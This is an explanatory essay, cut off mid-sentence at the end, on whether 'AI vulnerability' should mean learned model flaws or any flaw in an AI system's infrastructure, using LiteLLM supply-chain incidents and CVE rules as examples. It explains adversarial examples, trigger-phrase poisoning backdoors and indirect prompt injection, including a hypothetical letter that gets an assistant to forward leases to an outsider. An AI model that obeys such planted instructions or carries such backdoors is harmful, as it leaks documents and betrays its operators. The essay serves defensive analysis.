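# Model flaws and infrastructure flaws: what should count as an AI vulnerability

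## What a vulnerability is and what an AI system consists of

An AI service is a trained model plus whatever it takes to run it, including libraries, servers, stored documents, passwords and rented machines. Attackers can go after either part. Some feed a chatbot text that gets it to ignore its operator's instructions, which works because of what the model learned in training. Others break into the server that the chatbot runs on, much as they would break into any other server. Some people in AI security use the term "AI vulnerability" for both kinds of flaw, and others use it only for the first. The choice affects who receives a report of a flaw, who has to repair it and where a defender looks for trouble.

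A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. On 24 March, someone uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM is an open-source library for sending requests to language models from many providers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the altered versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. They contained code that searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent what it found to a domain the project does not own. Some of the people exposed may never have chosen LiteLLM, since agent frameworks and other tools could install it for them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes another attack in October, in which a malicious release stayed on PyPI for under two hours and also looked for the login files of AI coding assistants.

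Nothing in the project's account suggests that the attackers changed a model. LiteLLM passes requests to models, which would have answered as usual. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Cory Michal, security chief at the software-security company AppOmni, compared the March attack with earlier attacks on AI tools, but distinguished it from abuse of model behaviour and from prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads so that it follows them instead of its operator's. Both the comparison and the distinction are reasonable, so whether the attack involved an AI vulnerability depends on how the term is defined. One definition covers only flaws in what a model has learned. Another covers any exploitable flaw that endangers an AI system. A third view is that a flaw should be recorded against whichever software component someone can fix, which is seldom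 the model.

### Vulnerability, weakness, exploit and incident

Security teams take their working definition of a vulnerability from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. This voluntary international effort gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. The program authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign identifiers within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that handle flaws in their own products. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability.

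Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that they can use it when they need it. Stealing a company's secret weights (the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs) breaks confidentiality. Inserting false records into the training data breaks integrity, and crashing the server breaks availability.

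Confidentiality, integrity and availability are rather coarse categories when applied to AI. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), splits confidentiality into four grades: an attacker may read all of something, read part of it, infer its properties from how it behaves, or only observe that someone is using it and how often. The paper also divides integrity into four grades but leaves availability whole. The grades are useful because many attacks on models never touch the target directly. For example, a person can send a model thousands of questions and build an imitation from the answers without opening the weights file.

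A weakness is a general type of mistake, and a vulnerability is one occurrence of it in one product. The public list of types is the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE. SQL injection, for instance, is a weakness in which a program pastes a user's text into a database query, letting the user write their own commands. AhnLab's *LiteLLM Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-42208)* describes a vulnerability of this type in certain versions of LiteLLM. Users could remove the vulnerability by updating. Every CVE record has to give the type or cause of the flaw, and the CVE Program wants CNAs to take it from the CWE list where they can. An exploit is the technique or piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

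An incident is an event in which something went wrong for someone on a particular date. A software library can contain a vulnerability for years without an incident, and an attacker with a stolen password can cause an incident in a system that has no vulnerability.

Some AI registers use both words more broadly. In the AI Incident Database, a community project, an incident is any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, so a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian counts even if no one attacked the car. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) cites a count of 1,366 such incidents as of March 2026. The survey also covers AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, whose taxonomy includes ethics and performance as well as security. One AVID report describes a model that gave biased sentiment readings for a neutral sentence about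 the country where a film was shot. Under the CVE definition, this flaw would count as a vulnerability only if someone could exploit it to breach security.

The CVE Program also forbids CNAs to assign or refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology involved, and it includes artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. A CVE identifier therefore shows that a CNA judged something to be a vulnerability, but not whether it is an *AI* vulnerability.

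### What "infrastructure failure" covers

People tend to call any breakdown in the parts around a model an infrastructure failure. The term can refer to a coding flaw, a wrong setting, a hijacked dependency or an outage, and only some of these are vulnerabilities.

Coding flaws are the clearest case. Examples include the SQL injection in LiteLLM and another flaw in the public incident log of LiteLLM (2026). Under certain configurations, the library wrote complete request headers, including API keys, to logs and traces that anyone with access to the monitoring system could open. Although the keys leaked without any action by an outsider, the flaw still seems to fit the CVE definition, since someone authorized to read the logs but not to have the keys could take them.

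Whether an insecure setting counts as a vulnerability depends partly on who chose it. The CVE Program tells CNAs that they should normally count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user has made. For example, a model server that accepts requests from the whole internet without a password has a vulnerability if the supplier ships it that way and the documentation barely mentions it. If an administrator opened it against the manual's advice, there is no vulnerability to register, although the firm is just as exposed. CNAs may leave out insecure defaults that are well documented and widely known. The program acknowledges that decisions about defaults can be complicated and may draw more disputes than others.

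A hijacked dependency is a component that someone has made malicious before it reaches the people who trust it. CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code, such as a computer virus, as a vulnerability, because it is not a flaw in a product. However, they *may* treat a product as vulnerable when someone has modified it to become malicious. Each CNA decides, and two linked hijacks in March 2026 were treated differently. LiteLLM believes that its hijack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when building releases. GitHub, as CNA, filed a separate record for the Trivy hijack, the CVE Program's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), under the weakness type "Embedded Malicious Code". The entry in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA then added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

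OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), an advisory in an open-source vulnerability database, lists the same weakness type for the altered LiteLLM versions. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026) listed no CVE identifier for them, but NVD's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database's page on Trivy, links to the altered LiteLLM files in its references.

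Hijacks are also odd because the malicious code that users have to remove was written deliberately, and the mistake happened earlier. For the October release, The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) draws on the project's own analysis to trace the problem to a master key that ended up in a public repository in May and that the team never revoked. A leaked key is a lapse in how one project runs its systems, and the CVE definition, which covers weaknesses in products, does not obviously cover such lapses.

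An outage can happen without an attacker. In September 2026 one customer's LiteLLM servers kept running out of memory, and a single process grew to 61 gigabytes. LiteLLM traced this to a one-line change that made the record of failed attempts roughly double in size with every retry. The problem appeared only when the model provider kept failing while a supporting database was unreachable. Nobody exploited the flaw, but it would be a vulnerability if an outsider could cause both conditions at will. An attacker can also bring down a server that has no flaw by flooding it with requests. The CVE Program does not normally count that as a vulnerability, though it lets CNAs count the absence of a common defence as one.

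The presence of an attacker also separates security from safety in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), where safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate attack. Lin and colleagues compare the difference to sending a message. Noise on the line may garble the text, and a checksum, a short number computed from the text, lets the receiver notice. A checksum is useless against an enemy who rewrites the message, because the enemy can compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic and still open to remote hacking, and a medical system can keep its data from thieves while giving biased advice. Each kind of failure can cause the other, as when someone hijacks the car and it crashes. Some writers use the terms differently, and Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety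 Report* counts malicious use under safety. Their own definition of a vulnerability includes exploitable weaknesses in a system's operational environment, which would probably cover the leaked master key.

### The layers of an AI system

Suppose a firm builds a document assistant so that its staff can ask questions about the firm's contracts and letters.

A language model is at the centre of the system. The firm chooses an open-weight model, which is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, and gets it from a public hub, a website where developers post their models. The firm will never see the data the developer trained the model on, and the hub's operator may not have examined the file.

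A loading library reads the model file and rebuilds the model in the computer's memory. Some file formats store program objects, and turning these back into working form (deserialization) can run code that someone has hidden in the file. Volunteers maintain the library and have no connection with the people who trained the model. The inference server, another open-source project, then keeps the model ready, takes requests over the network and returns text. The firm installs the server and decides who can reach it.

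The model has learned nothing about the firm's contracts, so the firm adds a search index, a store of its documents split into passages. For each question, software looks up the passages that seem relevant and puts them into the model's input. The firm runs the index, but customers, landlords and opposing lawyers wrote many of the letters in it, so they supply some of the text in that input.

The assistant also has an email tool. A language model only produces text, so to send a message, it writes a request in an agreed format, with a recipient and a body, and ordinary software carries out the request using the firm's mail account. The firm's programmers wrote the code that connects these parts, often called glue code. The assistant runs on GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic, rented from a cloud company and housed in its data centre. The cloud company maintains the hardware and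 is supposed to keep each customer's programs and data separate.

Suppose an employee asks when the warehouse lease runs out and requests that the landlord be told the firm wants to renew. The glue code sends the question to the search index, retrieves three passages from the lease and two from old correspondence, and joins them to the question. The inference server runs the model on this text on the rented GPUs. The model produces a date and a request to send an email, and the glue code passes the request to the email tool, which sends a message outside the firm. Unless someone has built a way to do so, the software cannot reliably distinguish the employee's words from the landlord's.

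*How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, from the US research institute RAND, covers much the same layers and adds output handling, where other software may trust what a model produces without checking it. According to RAND, most real-world failures occur in the glue code and "not in the model itself". It gives no figures for this, so the claim is best taken as an experienced judgement.

The pipeline is everything in the assistant apart from the weights, plus the developer's data collection and training code. A model-level flaw is a flaw in what the model has learned, and it stays with the weights wherever anyone runs them. For example, if the assistant's model tends to obey instructions it finds in letters, moving it to another cloud company will not fix this. A pipeline-level flaw is in the software, settings, supply chain or hardware around the weights, and fixing it doesn't require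 changing them.

The firm is what security writers call a deployer: it puts the system to use, while others developed the model and most of the software. It depends on at least five outside parties and can look inside few of them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues regard this as one of the main obstacles to defending AI systems, since developers who take in someone else's dataset or trained model have no established way to measure the risk that comes with it. They propose dividing a system by what attackers want to reach. Their list has eight kinds of asset:

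- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters, which include the weights
- the criteria for testing and monitoring
- the results of that testing and monitoring
- hyperparameters, the settings for the model's design and training

An attacker who controls one asset usually has less control over the next. Someone who can freely change the training data can only influence the model trained on it. Someone who can rewrite the email tool's description can add words to the model's input, but cannot read or delete the rest of it. A problem far upstream may therefore have a weaker effect by the time it reaches the firm, but it may also show no visible sign of where it started.

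### Four questions for classifying a flaw

People who disagree about whether a flaw is an AI vulnerability are often answering different questions about it. There are four worth keeping apart:

1. Where does the defect sit?
2. How does the attack work?
3. What does it harm?
4. Who can repair it?

Suppose the loading library has a flaw that lets a model file run hidden code. An attacker puts such code in a copy of a popular model and posts it on the hub, and the firm downloads it. When the library opens the file, the code changes some of the weights in memory, and from then on the assistant tends to leave penalty clauses out of its summaries.

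The defect is in the library, so it is a pipeline-level flaw. The attack uses deserialization, which also works against non-AI software, although choosing which weights to change takes some knowledge of models. The attack harms the model, which now gives wrong answers. The library's maintainers can stop it from running code it finds in a file, the hub's operator can take the copy down, and the firm has to load clean weights. The developer of the original model has nothing to repair, because the published weights were fine. People who classify by location or repair will therefore call this a software flaw, while those who classify by harm will call it an attack on AI.

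Suppose instead that the hidden code leaves the weights alone and steals the firm's cloud password. The flaw in the library is the same, and the same update removes it. Only the harm is different, because the attacker had a different goal. It therefore seems wise to be careful with harm as a criterion, because it describes a particular attack, and one flaw can allow many different attacks.

The answers can also diverge in the other direction. If a landlord's letter contains an instruction to forward all leases to an outside address, and the model complies, the attack exploits what the model has learned, but the harm is an ordinary document leak. The firm can prevent a repeat without changing the weights by blocking the email tool from writing to unknown addresses, though the model would still tend to follow instructions in letters.

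A single attack may also use both kinds of flaw in sequence. In an example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, a conventional code-injection flaw lets an attacker alter a model's input, which then allows prompt injection against other users and agents downstream.

For the LiteLLM hijack of March 2026, the four answers agree more closely. As far as the project could tell, the defect was in the security of its publishing process. The attack used malicious code to steal credentials, and the harm was the loss of their secrecy. The project could withdraw the two versions, and each affected user then had to replace their own keys and passwords. None of these answers involves a model's weights. The case is connected with AI through the library's purpose and because some of the secrets on the machines where it runs are keys to AI services.

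## The case for counting only flaws in what a model has learned

On the narrow definition, the LiteLLM hijack is a software security problem that happened to affect people who use AI. The cleanup would have been the same if the library had handled invoices. A memory bug in a model server is much like a memory bug in any other software. Security engineers knew what causes such bugs and how to fix them long before servers ran language models, and the label "AI vulnerability" would not help them find one.

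Flaws in behaviour learned from data are harder to classify as ordinary security failures. A developer can write every line of training code correctly, protect every password and still release a model that a stranger can manipulate with a well-chosen picture or sentence. The stranger doesn't have to break in, and the software runs as its programmers intended. People who favour the narrow definition see this as the new problem and want to reserve the term "AI vulnerability" for it.

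The Belfer Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, made an early and strong version of the argument. It contrasted traditional cyberattacks, which result from bugs or human mistakes in code, with attacks on AI, which it traced to "inherent limitations in the underlying AI algorithms that currently cannot be fixed". This claims both that the flaws come from the algorithms and that nobody can currently fix them, but the narrow definition needs only the first claim. Even if someone found a way to fix learned flaws, those flaws would still have a different cause from a memory bug and take different skills to find.

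### Adversarial examples

During training, a program shows the model many examples and computes a loss for each, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The program then works out which way to nudge each weight to make the loss smaller. An attacker can use the same method to make the loss larger by nudging the input and leaving the weights unchanged. The result is an adversarial example, an input that looks almost unchanged to a person but that the model gets wrong.

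Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula for the nudge:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $J$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ measures how quickly the loss rises as each number in the input increases. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, up or down, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. Every pixel in a picture therefore changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.

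Suppose a simple model recognises stop signs in pictures of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, which is either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign". One photograph of a stop sign scores +0.6, so the model classifies it correctly. The attacker sets $\epsilon$ to 0.01, then darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one by that amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but 1,000 of them lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the model no longer classifies the photograph as a stop sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.03.

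With only 10 pixels, the same attack would move the total by just 0.01. In general, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs, so a model with many inputs can be sensitive to changes too small for a person to notice. For a model that only multiplies and adds, this attack does as much damage as any change within the same limit can. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the formula to work on them too.

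Their experiments supported this. A simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on altered ones. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes to the digits were fairly large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such images. The researchers also fooled a much larger network on a colour photograph, with a change equal to the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

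Attackers outside the laboratory may not use gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. The researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The formula shows how little change is needed in the worst case, but an attacker can exploit the same kind of weakness by trial and error.

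### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data used to train a model. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. To plant a backdoor, the attacker writes documents in which a chosen trigger phrase is followed by the behaviour they want. If the documents end up in the training data, the model may learn the connection. It then behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

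Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. Larger models would then be safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

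The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work assumed a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which would have required roughly 155,000 documents of the same average length.

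In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The researchers resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

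These results are good evidence that adding clean data does not dilute a backdoor as people had assumed, but weaker evidence that someone could poison a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

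Even so, poisoning fits the narrow definition well in one respect. Deleting all 250 documents after training does not change the model, because the connection between trigger and behaviour is already in the weights.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and uses the whole sequence to predict what comes next. In the document assistant described earlier, the sequence might begin with the firm's standing instructions, continue with an employee's question and end with passages from a landlord's letter. A programmer would class the first two parts as instructions and the letter as data, but nothing in the model's architecture stops it from treating a sentence in the letter as an instruction.

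Developers try to separate the operator's instructions from text that comes from elsewhere. They label each part and train models to give more weight to the operator's instructions. However, the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and the model has learned to follow them usually but not always. An attacker only has to find wording for which this learned behavior fails. An operating system, by contrast, runs code that checks the user's permissions every time it is asked to open a file.

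It is also hard to say exactly what the model should have learned instead. Suppose the letter asks the firm to confirm a date with the landlord's agent. The assistant should confirm it if the employee told it to deal with the letter, but not if the employee asked only for a summary. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be safer but much less useful.

Vassilev and colleagues separate direct prompt injection, where the user writes the hostile text, from indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants it in something the model will read. The user is often the victim of indirect injection. Planted text can get a model to leak private documents, misreport a source or waste time on a long task before it answers. Their taxonomy also covers defences such as filtering and special training, but they do not think current defences stop every technique. They suggest that application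 designers may want to assume that injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text.

Prompt injection is a less clear example of a learned flaw than the other two. The model's tendency to follow instructions in a letter is in the weights, but someone also decided to build the model with one channel, and the firm's glue code put the letter into that channel. A supporter of the narrow definition can reply that joining pieces of text is dangerous only because of how the model responds.

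### What sets learned flaws apart

Supporters of the narrow definition can point to several differences, some clearer than others, between flaws in what a model has learned and ordinary software vulnerabilities.

A flaw in what a model has learned differs from most software flaws because no line of code is faulty. When the maintainers of a library repair an SQL injection flaw, they can point to the lines they changed. Nobody can do this for a model that misreads a stop sign, since its program multiplies and adds correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the weakness was a side effect of a sensible design choice. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, but the same linearity lets many tiny changes to the input add up. Some ordinary flaws may have no faulty line either, such as a protocol designed to send passwords unencrypted, but an engineer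 can read the protocol's design and see the mistake.

Behaviour can also vary between runs. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail on the next attempt. Researchers therefore tend to report how often an attack succeeds, and 20 failed attempts do not show that an attack never works. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in some unwanted way, there are prompts that will bring the behaviour out. If so, training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it would leave the model open to attack. Variation is still a poor test of whether a flaw is learned, because an image classifier will normally make the same mistake every time it sees the same altered picture, while some ordinary software bugs depend on timing and appear only in some runs.

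The transfer of attacks between models is stronger evidence for a separate category. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even if the two have different designs or learned from different parts of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with an ordinary network and one trained on adversarial examples to make it more resistant. The resistant network misclassified 19.6% of the images made to fool the ordinary one, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made to fool the resistant one. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a model they own and use it against one they cannot inspect. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this also works for some text that bypasses language models' restrictions, so openly published weights can help people attack closed services.

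Ordinary vulnerabilities spread between products too, but usually because the products share code, such as a library. Two firms that write their own servers probably won't have the same bug. Models can share a weakness even when they have no code or weights in common, which suggests that the weakness comes from learning itself, or at least from the way people currently train models.

Finally, people cannot find defects by reading a model's weights. An engineer can read a library's source code to follow what it does with a password, but a model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and no single number means "obey the landlord". *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides by the NIST taxonomy's lead author, calls weights "meaningless to scan". The slides also advise people to scan models they have downloaded, but this probably refers to searching the model file for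 hidden code, which is a pipeline-level flaw. Such a scan will not find a backdoor that the model has learned.

This difference may shrink. Vassilev and colleagues mention research that tries to find backdoors by working out what a model's internal parts do, and a joint programme between NIST and DARPA, the US defence research agency, to detect them. They also mention a proposed kind of backdoor that, in theory, nobody could detect. For now, an organisation that downloads a model generally has to judge it by testing its behaviour, and those tests can miss a backdoor if the organisation doesn't know its trigger.

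### Who draws the line

The NIST taxonomy is probably the most prominent document that separates the two kinds of flaw. It covers adversarial machine learning, which it defines as the study of attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". It notes that AI systems also face more traditional attacks, including those on the platforms where they run, but leaves these to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. Vassilev's slides also set aside cybersecurity flaws in the platform and refer readers to a separate NIST document on secure software development.

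The taxonomy applies the same test to supply-chain attacks, which have their own heading. It accepts that AI is software and inherits many familiar problems, such as dependence on other people's components, but it counts an attack as adversarial machine learning only if the attack relies on the statistical and data-based properties of a model. The two kinds of attack it describes under this heading are data poisoning and model poisoning, in which someone offers a model they have deliberately corrupted. The LiteLLM hijack was a supply-chain attack in the usual sense, but it would fail the test.

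Even here, learned flaws and infrastructure flaws cannot always be separated cleanly. Vassilev and colleagues include the source code of the learning algorithm, and any third-party libraries it uses, among the things an attacker might control. An attacker with that control could plant a backdoor during training. An ordinary software compromise would then have caused a learned flaw, although backdoored weights are themselves a boundary case.

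Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) make a similar distinction but set the boundary differently in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide to known attacks from the Japan AI Safety Institute. They assume that the reader already has general protections, such as controls against unauthorised network access, and concentrate on attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that manipulate or misuse its inputs and outputs. They exclude cases where a thief breaks into a server and copies a model, unless the attack also interferes with processes specific to AI.

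Most of the guide's eleven attack types fit the narrow definition, including poisoning, adversarial examples, prompt injection and attempts to recover training data from a model's answers. Two of the others are harder to fit. In code injection, an attacker distributes a model file containing malicious code. According to the guide, this can work with any type of model, so it does not depend on anything the model has learned. Rowhammer disturbs a computer's physical memory and can corrupt a model's weights by flipping stored bits, but the flaw it exploits is in the memory chip.

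Kiribuchi and colleagues also note that the NIST taxonomy has no entry for their code injection category. Both documents therefore treat ordinary intrusions as belonging elsewhere, but they use different tests. Vassilev and colleagues ask whether the attack exploits the way models learn from data, while Kiribuchi and colleagues ask whether it interferes with AI processes. The first test is close to the narrow definition, but the second also covers some pipeline-level flaws, because an attack can disrupt a model without exploiting anything in its weights.

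Both groups were deciding what to put in a document, not defining "AI vulnerability" for everyone, and neither claims that a flaw outside its boundary cannot be one. Kiribuchi and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Yao and colleagues that sorts the vulnerabilities of language models into "AI-Inherent" and "Non-AI-Inherent", and so counts both kinds as vulnerabilities of the model.

### Attackers who ignore the line

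The main objection is that attackers have no reason to care how a flaw arose. Someone who wants the document assistant to leave out penalty clauses could plant an instruction in a letter or break into the server and edit the stored contracts, and will presumably choose whichever is easier. The firm gets a wrong summary either way, and a security team that looked only for learned flaws would check only the first of these routes.

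An attack can also begin with an infrastructure flaw and then exploit a model flaw. The formula for adversarial examples needs the model's gradients, which are easiest to compute with a copy of the weights. An attacker could get that copy through an ordinary server break-in. Kiribuchi and colleagues exclude such a theft from their guide, but they include several attacks that rely on access to the model's internal information, which the theft can provide.

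Vassilev and colleagues accept much of this. They write that studies of real vulnerabilities suggest that security is "best addressed comprehensively", covering data, models, software, networks and storage. They also warn that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model. So they clearly did not mean the boundary they drew between the two as advice to defend only one side.

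They would probably reply that a field of study still needs a boundary, even if an attacker doesn't. Souly and colleagues had to train 72 models to study poisoning, whereas someone looking for a memory bug reads and tests code. The two jobs require different knowledge and equipment. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, so the subject is already large without the rest of computer security. A taxonomy that included platform flaws would also have to repeat catalogues that other people maintain.

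This is a good reason to study learned flaws separately, but it gives only limited support to the narrow definition, because the field is already called adversarial machine learning and can keep its boundary whatever "AI vulnerability" means. The better argument for the narrow definition is that learned flaws have different causes from infrastructure flaws and take different methods to find. But that distinction mainly helps people who investigate flaws. A firm deciding what to protect also needs to know about the open server, and a guide that assumes ordinary security is in place will be of limited use to a firm that lacks it.

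## The case for counting every flaw that endangers an AI system

The staff who use the document assistant rely on more than its model. They get a correct answer only if the search index finds the right passages, the inference server runs the correct weights, and the glue code passes everything on unaltered. The broad definition therefore counts any exploitable flaw, in any component, that endangers the assistant.

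A narrower label may also leave some flaws without a team responsible for them. Suppose the firm has an AI team that tests how the model responds to hostile prompts, and an IT team that keeps the servers up to date. The IT team has no obvious reason to examine the code that joins letters to questions, because it runs without errors, and neither does the AI team, because the code is outside the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an open project at the standards body OASIS, describes a similar problem in which so many parties collect data, build models, integrate applications and supply infrastructure that it is becoming harder to determine who is responsible for a failure. If the term "AI vulnerability" covered flaws in the joining code, a team whose job is to find AI vulnerabilities would have to examine that code,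 though the label wouldn't make anyone repair the flaws.

### One red team or two

A red team attacks a system as a real adversary would, so that the system's owner can find weak points first. Cyber red teams have done this for decades. AI red-teaming is much newer and mostly means trying to make a model misbehave. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming, and that teams should combine the two kinds of expertise. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, does not properly imitate real attackers, who exploit whichever part is weakest.

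The paper uses a review of published work to show how far apart the cyber and AI red-teaming communities are. None of the 69 papers on cyber red-teaming described a team exploiting an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red-teaming did, but none reported scanning a system for weak points or exploiting its conventional software. The gap is wide, even though published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies' teams do and some of the cyber papers may concern systems with no AI in them.

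Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view that AI and software differ in kind, so each should have red teams that concentrate on its own problems. Its supporters have proposed separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) with different rules. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

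Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the two types of system are fundamentally different, their vulnerabilities are not, because attackers take the easiest route through both. This seems too strong, since flaws that the same attacker could exploit can still need different fixes. The same paper also describes real differences. People often fail to predict how AI models will go wrong, struggle to explain the failures afterwards, and have no known fix for many of the best-known flaws. The more modest claim, that one team should test for both kinds of flaw, doesn't require the flaws to be alike.

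Some flaws in conventional systems also lack a fix. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry blocks particular exploits where it can, makes attacks harder and adds layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for models. They would treat an unpatchable AI flaw as a class, like a CWE weakness type, and each specific form of the attack as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. Prompt injection would be a class, and a way of getting the document assistant to forward leases would be one instance. This would give learned flaws and server bugs a common vocabulary, but it is unclear how to count instances when an attacker can reword an instruction indefinitely.

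The paper's example of poor coordination is weaker evidence for a merger. Researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that let people extract training data from a model, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better disclosure might have prevented this, but a separate centre for AI flaws could presumably have passed on the warning just as well.

### Safe parts in unsafe systems, and the reverse

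Two claims about how components combine give stronger support to the broad definition. Sinha and colleagues take both from earlier research on the safety and dependability of computer systems.

One claim is that a system can be vulnerable even if each of its components is safe and secure on its own. Suppose the document assistant's search index checks which files each employee may read, and the firm adds a cache, which saves answers in case someone repeats a question. A director asks about planned redundancies. The index confirms that she may read the confidential file about them, and the cache saves the answer. When a clerk without access to the file asks the same question, the cache returns the saved answer before the index can check anything. Both components work as designed and the model behaves correctly, but the clerk learns what the file contains. The Coalition for Secure AI warns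 of a larger version of this problem, in which a badly isolated cache leaks answers between organisations that share a service. Testing the model, the index and the cache separately would not find such a flaw.

The other claim is that people can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. For example, if the assistant's email tool can send only to approved addresses, it can't send leases to a stranger even if the model obeys a hostile letter. The security foundation OWASP gives similar advice in the 2026 edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. The security company Invicti's summary of the list, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), quotes the advice as "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." In the announcement from OWASP (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommended enforceable controls on what AI systems can access,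 decide and do. Such controls have limits, since a list of approved addresses doesn't stop a letter from persuading the model to leave a penalty clause out of a summary.

Both claims are good reasons to examine the whole system, but the second makes the broad definition harder to apply. If a control can make a flawed component harmless, whether the flaw endangers the system depends on how each firm has set up that system. The same flaw could then count as an AI vulnerability at a firm with an unrestricted email tool but not at a firm with a restricted one.

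### From an ordinary flaw to an attack on the model

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues offer a method for working out when an ordinary flaw matters to the AI. For each flaw they know about, defenders ask what it would let an attacker do to the system's AI assets, such as its datasets, inputs and weights. They then compare the answers with a list of what each known attack requires. One ability on the list, which the paper calls "contribute", is particularly useful against AI. It means being able to add data without being able to read what is already there, and it is enough for prompt injection and some kinds of poisoning.

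Suppose the web page for adding documents to the assistant's search index fails to check whether the sender has logged in. This is a familiar flaw that could occur in any web application. An attacker could use it as follows:

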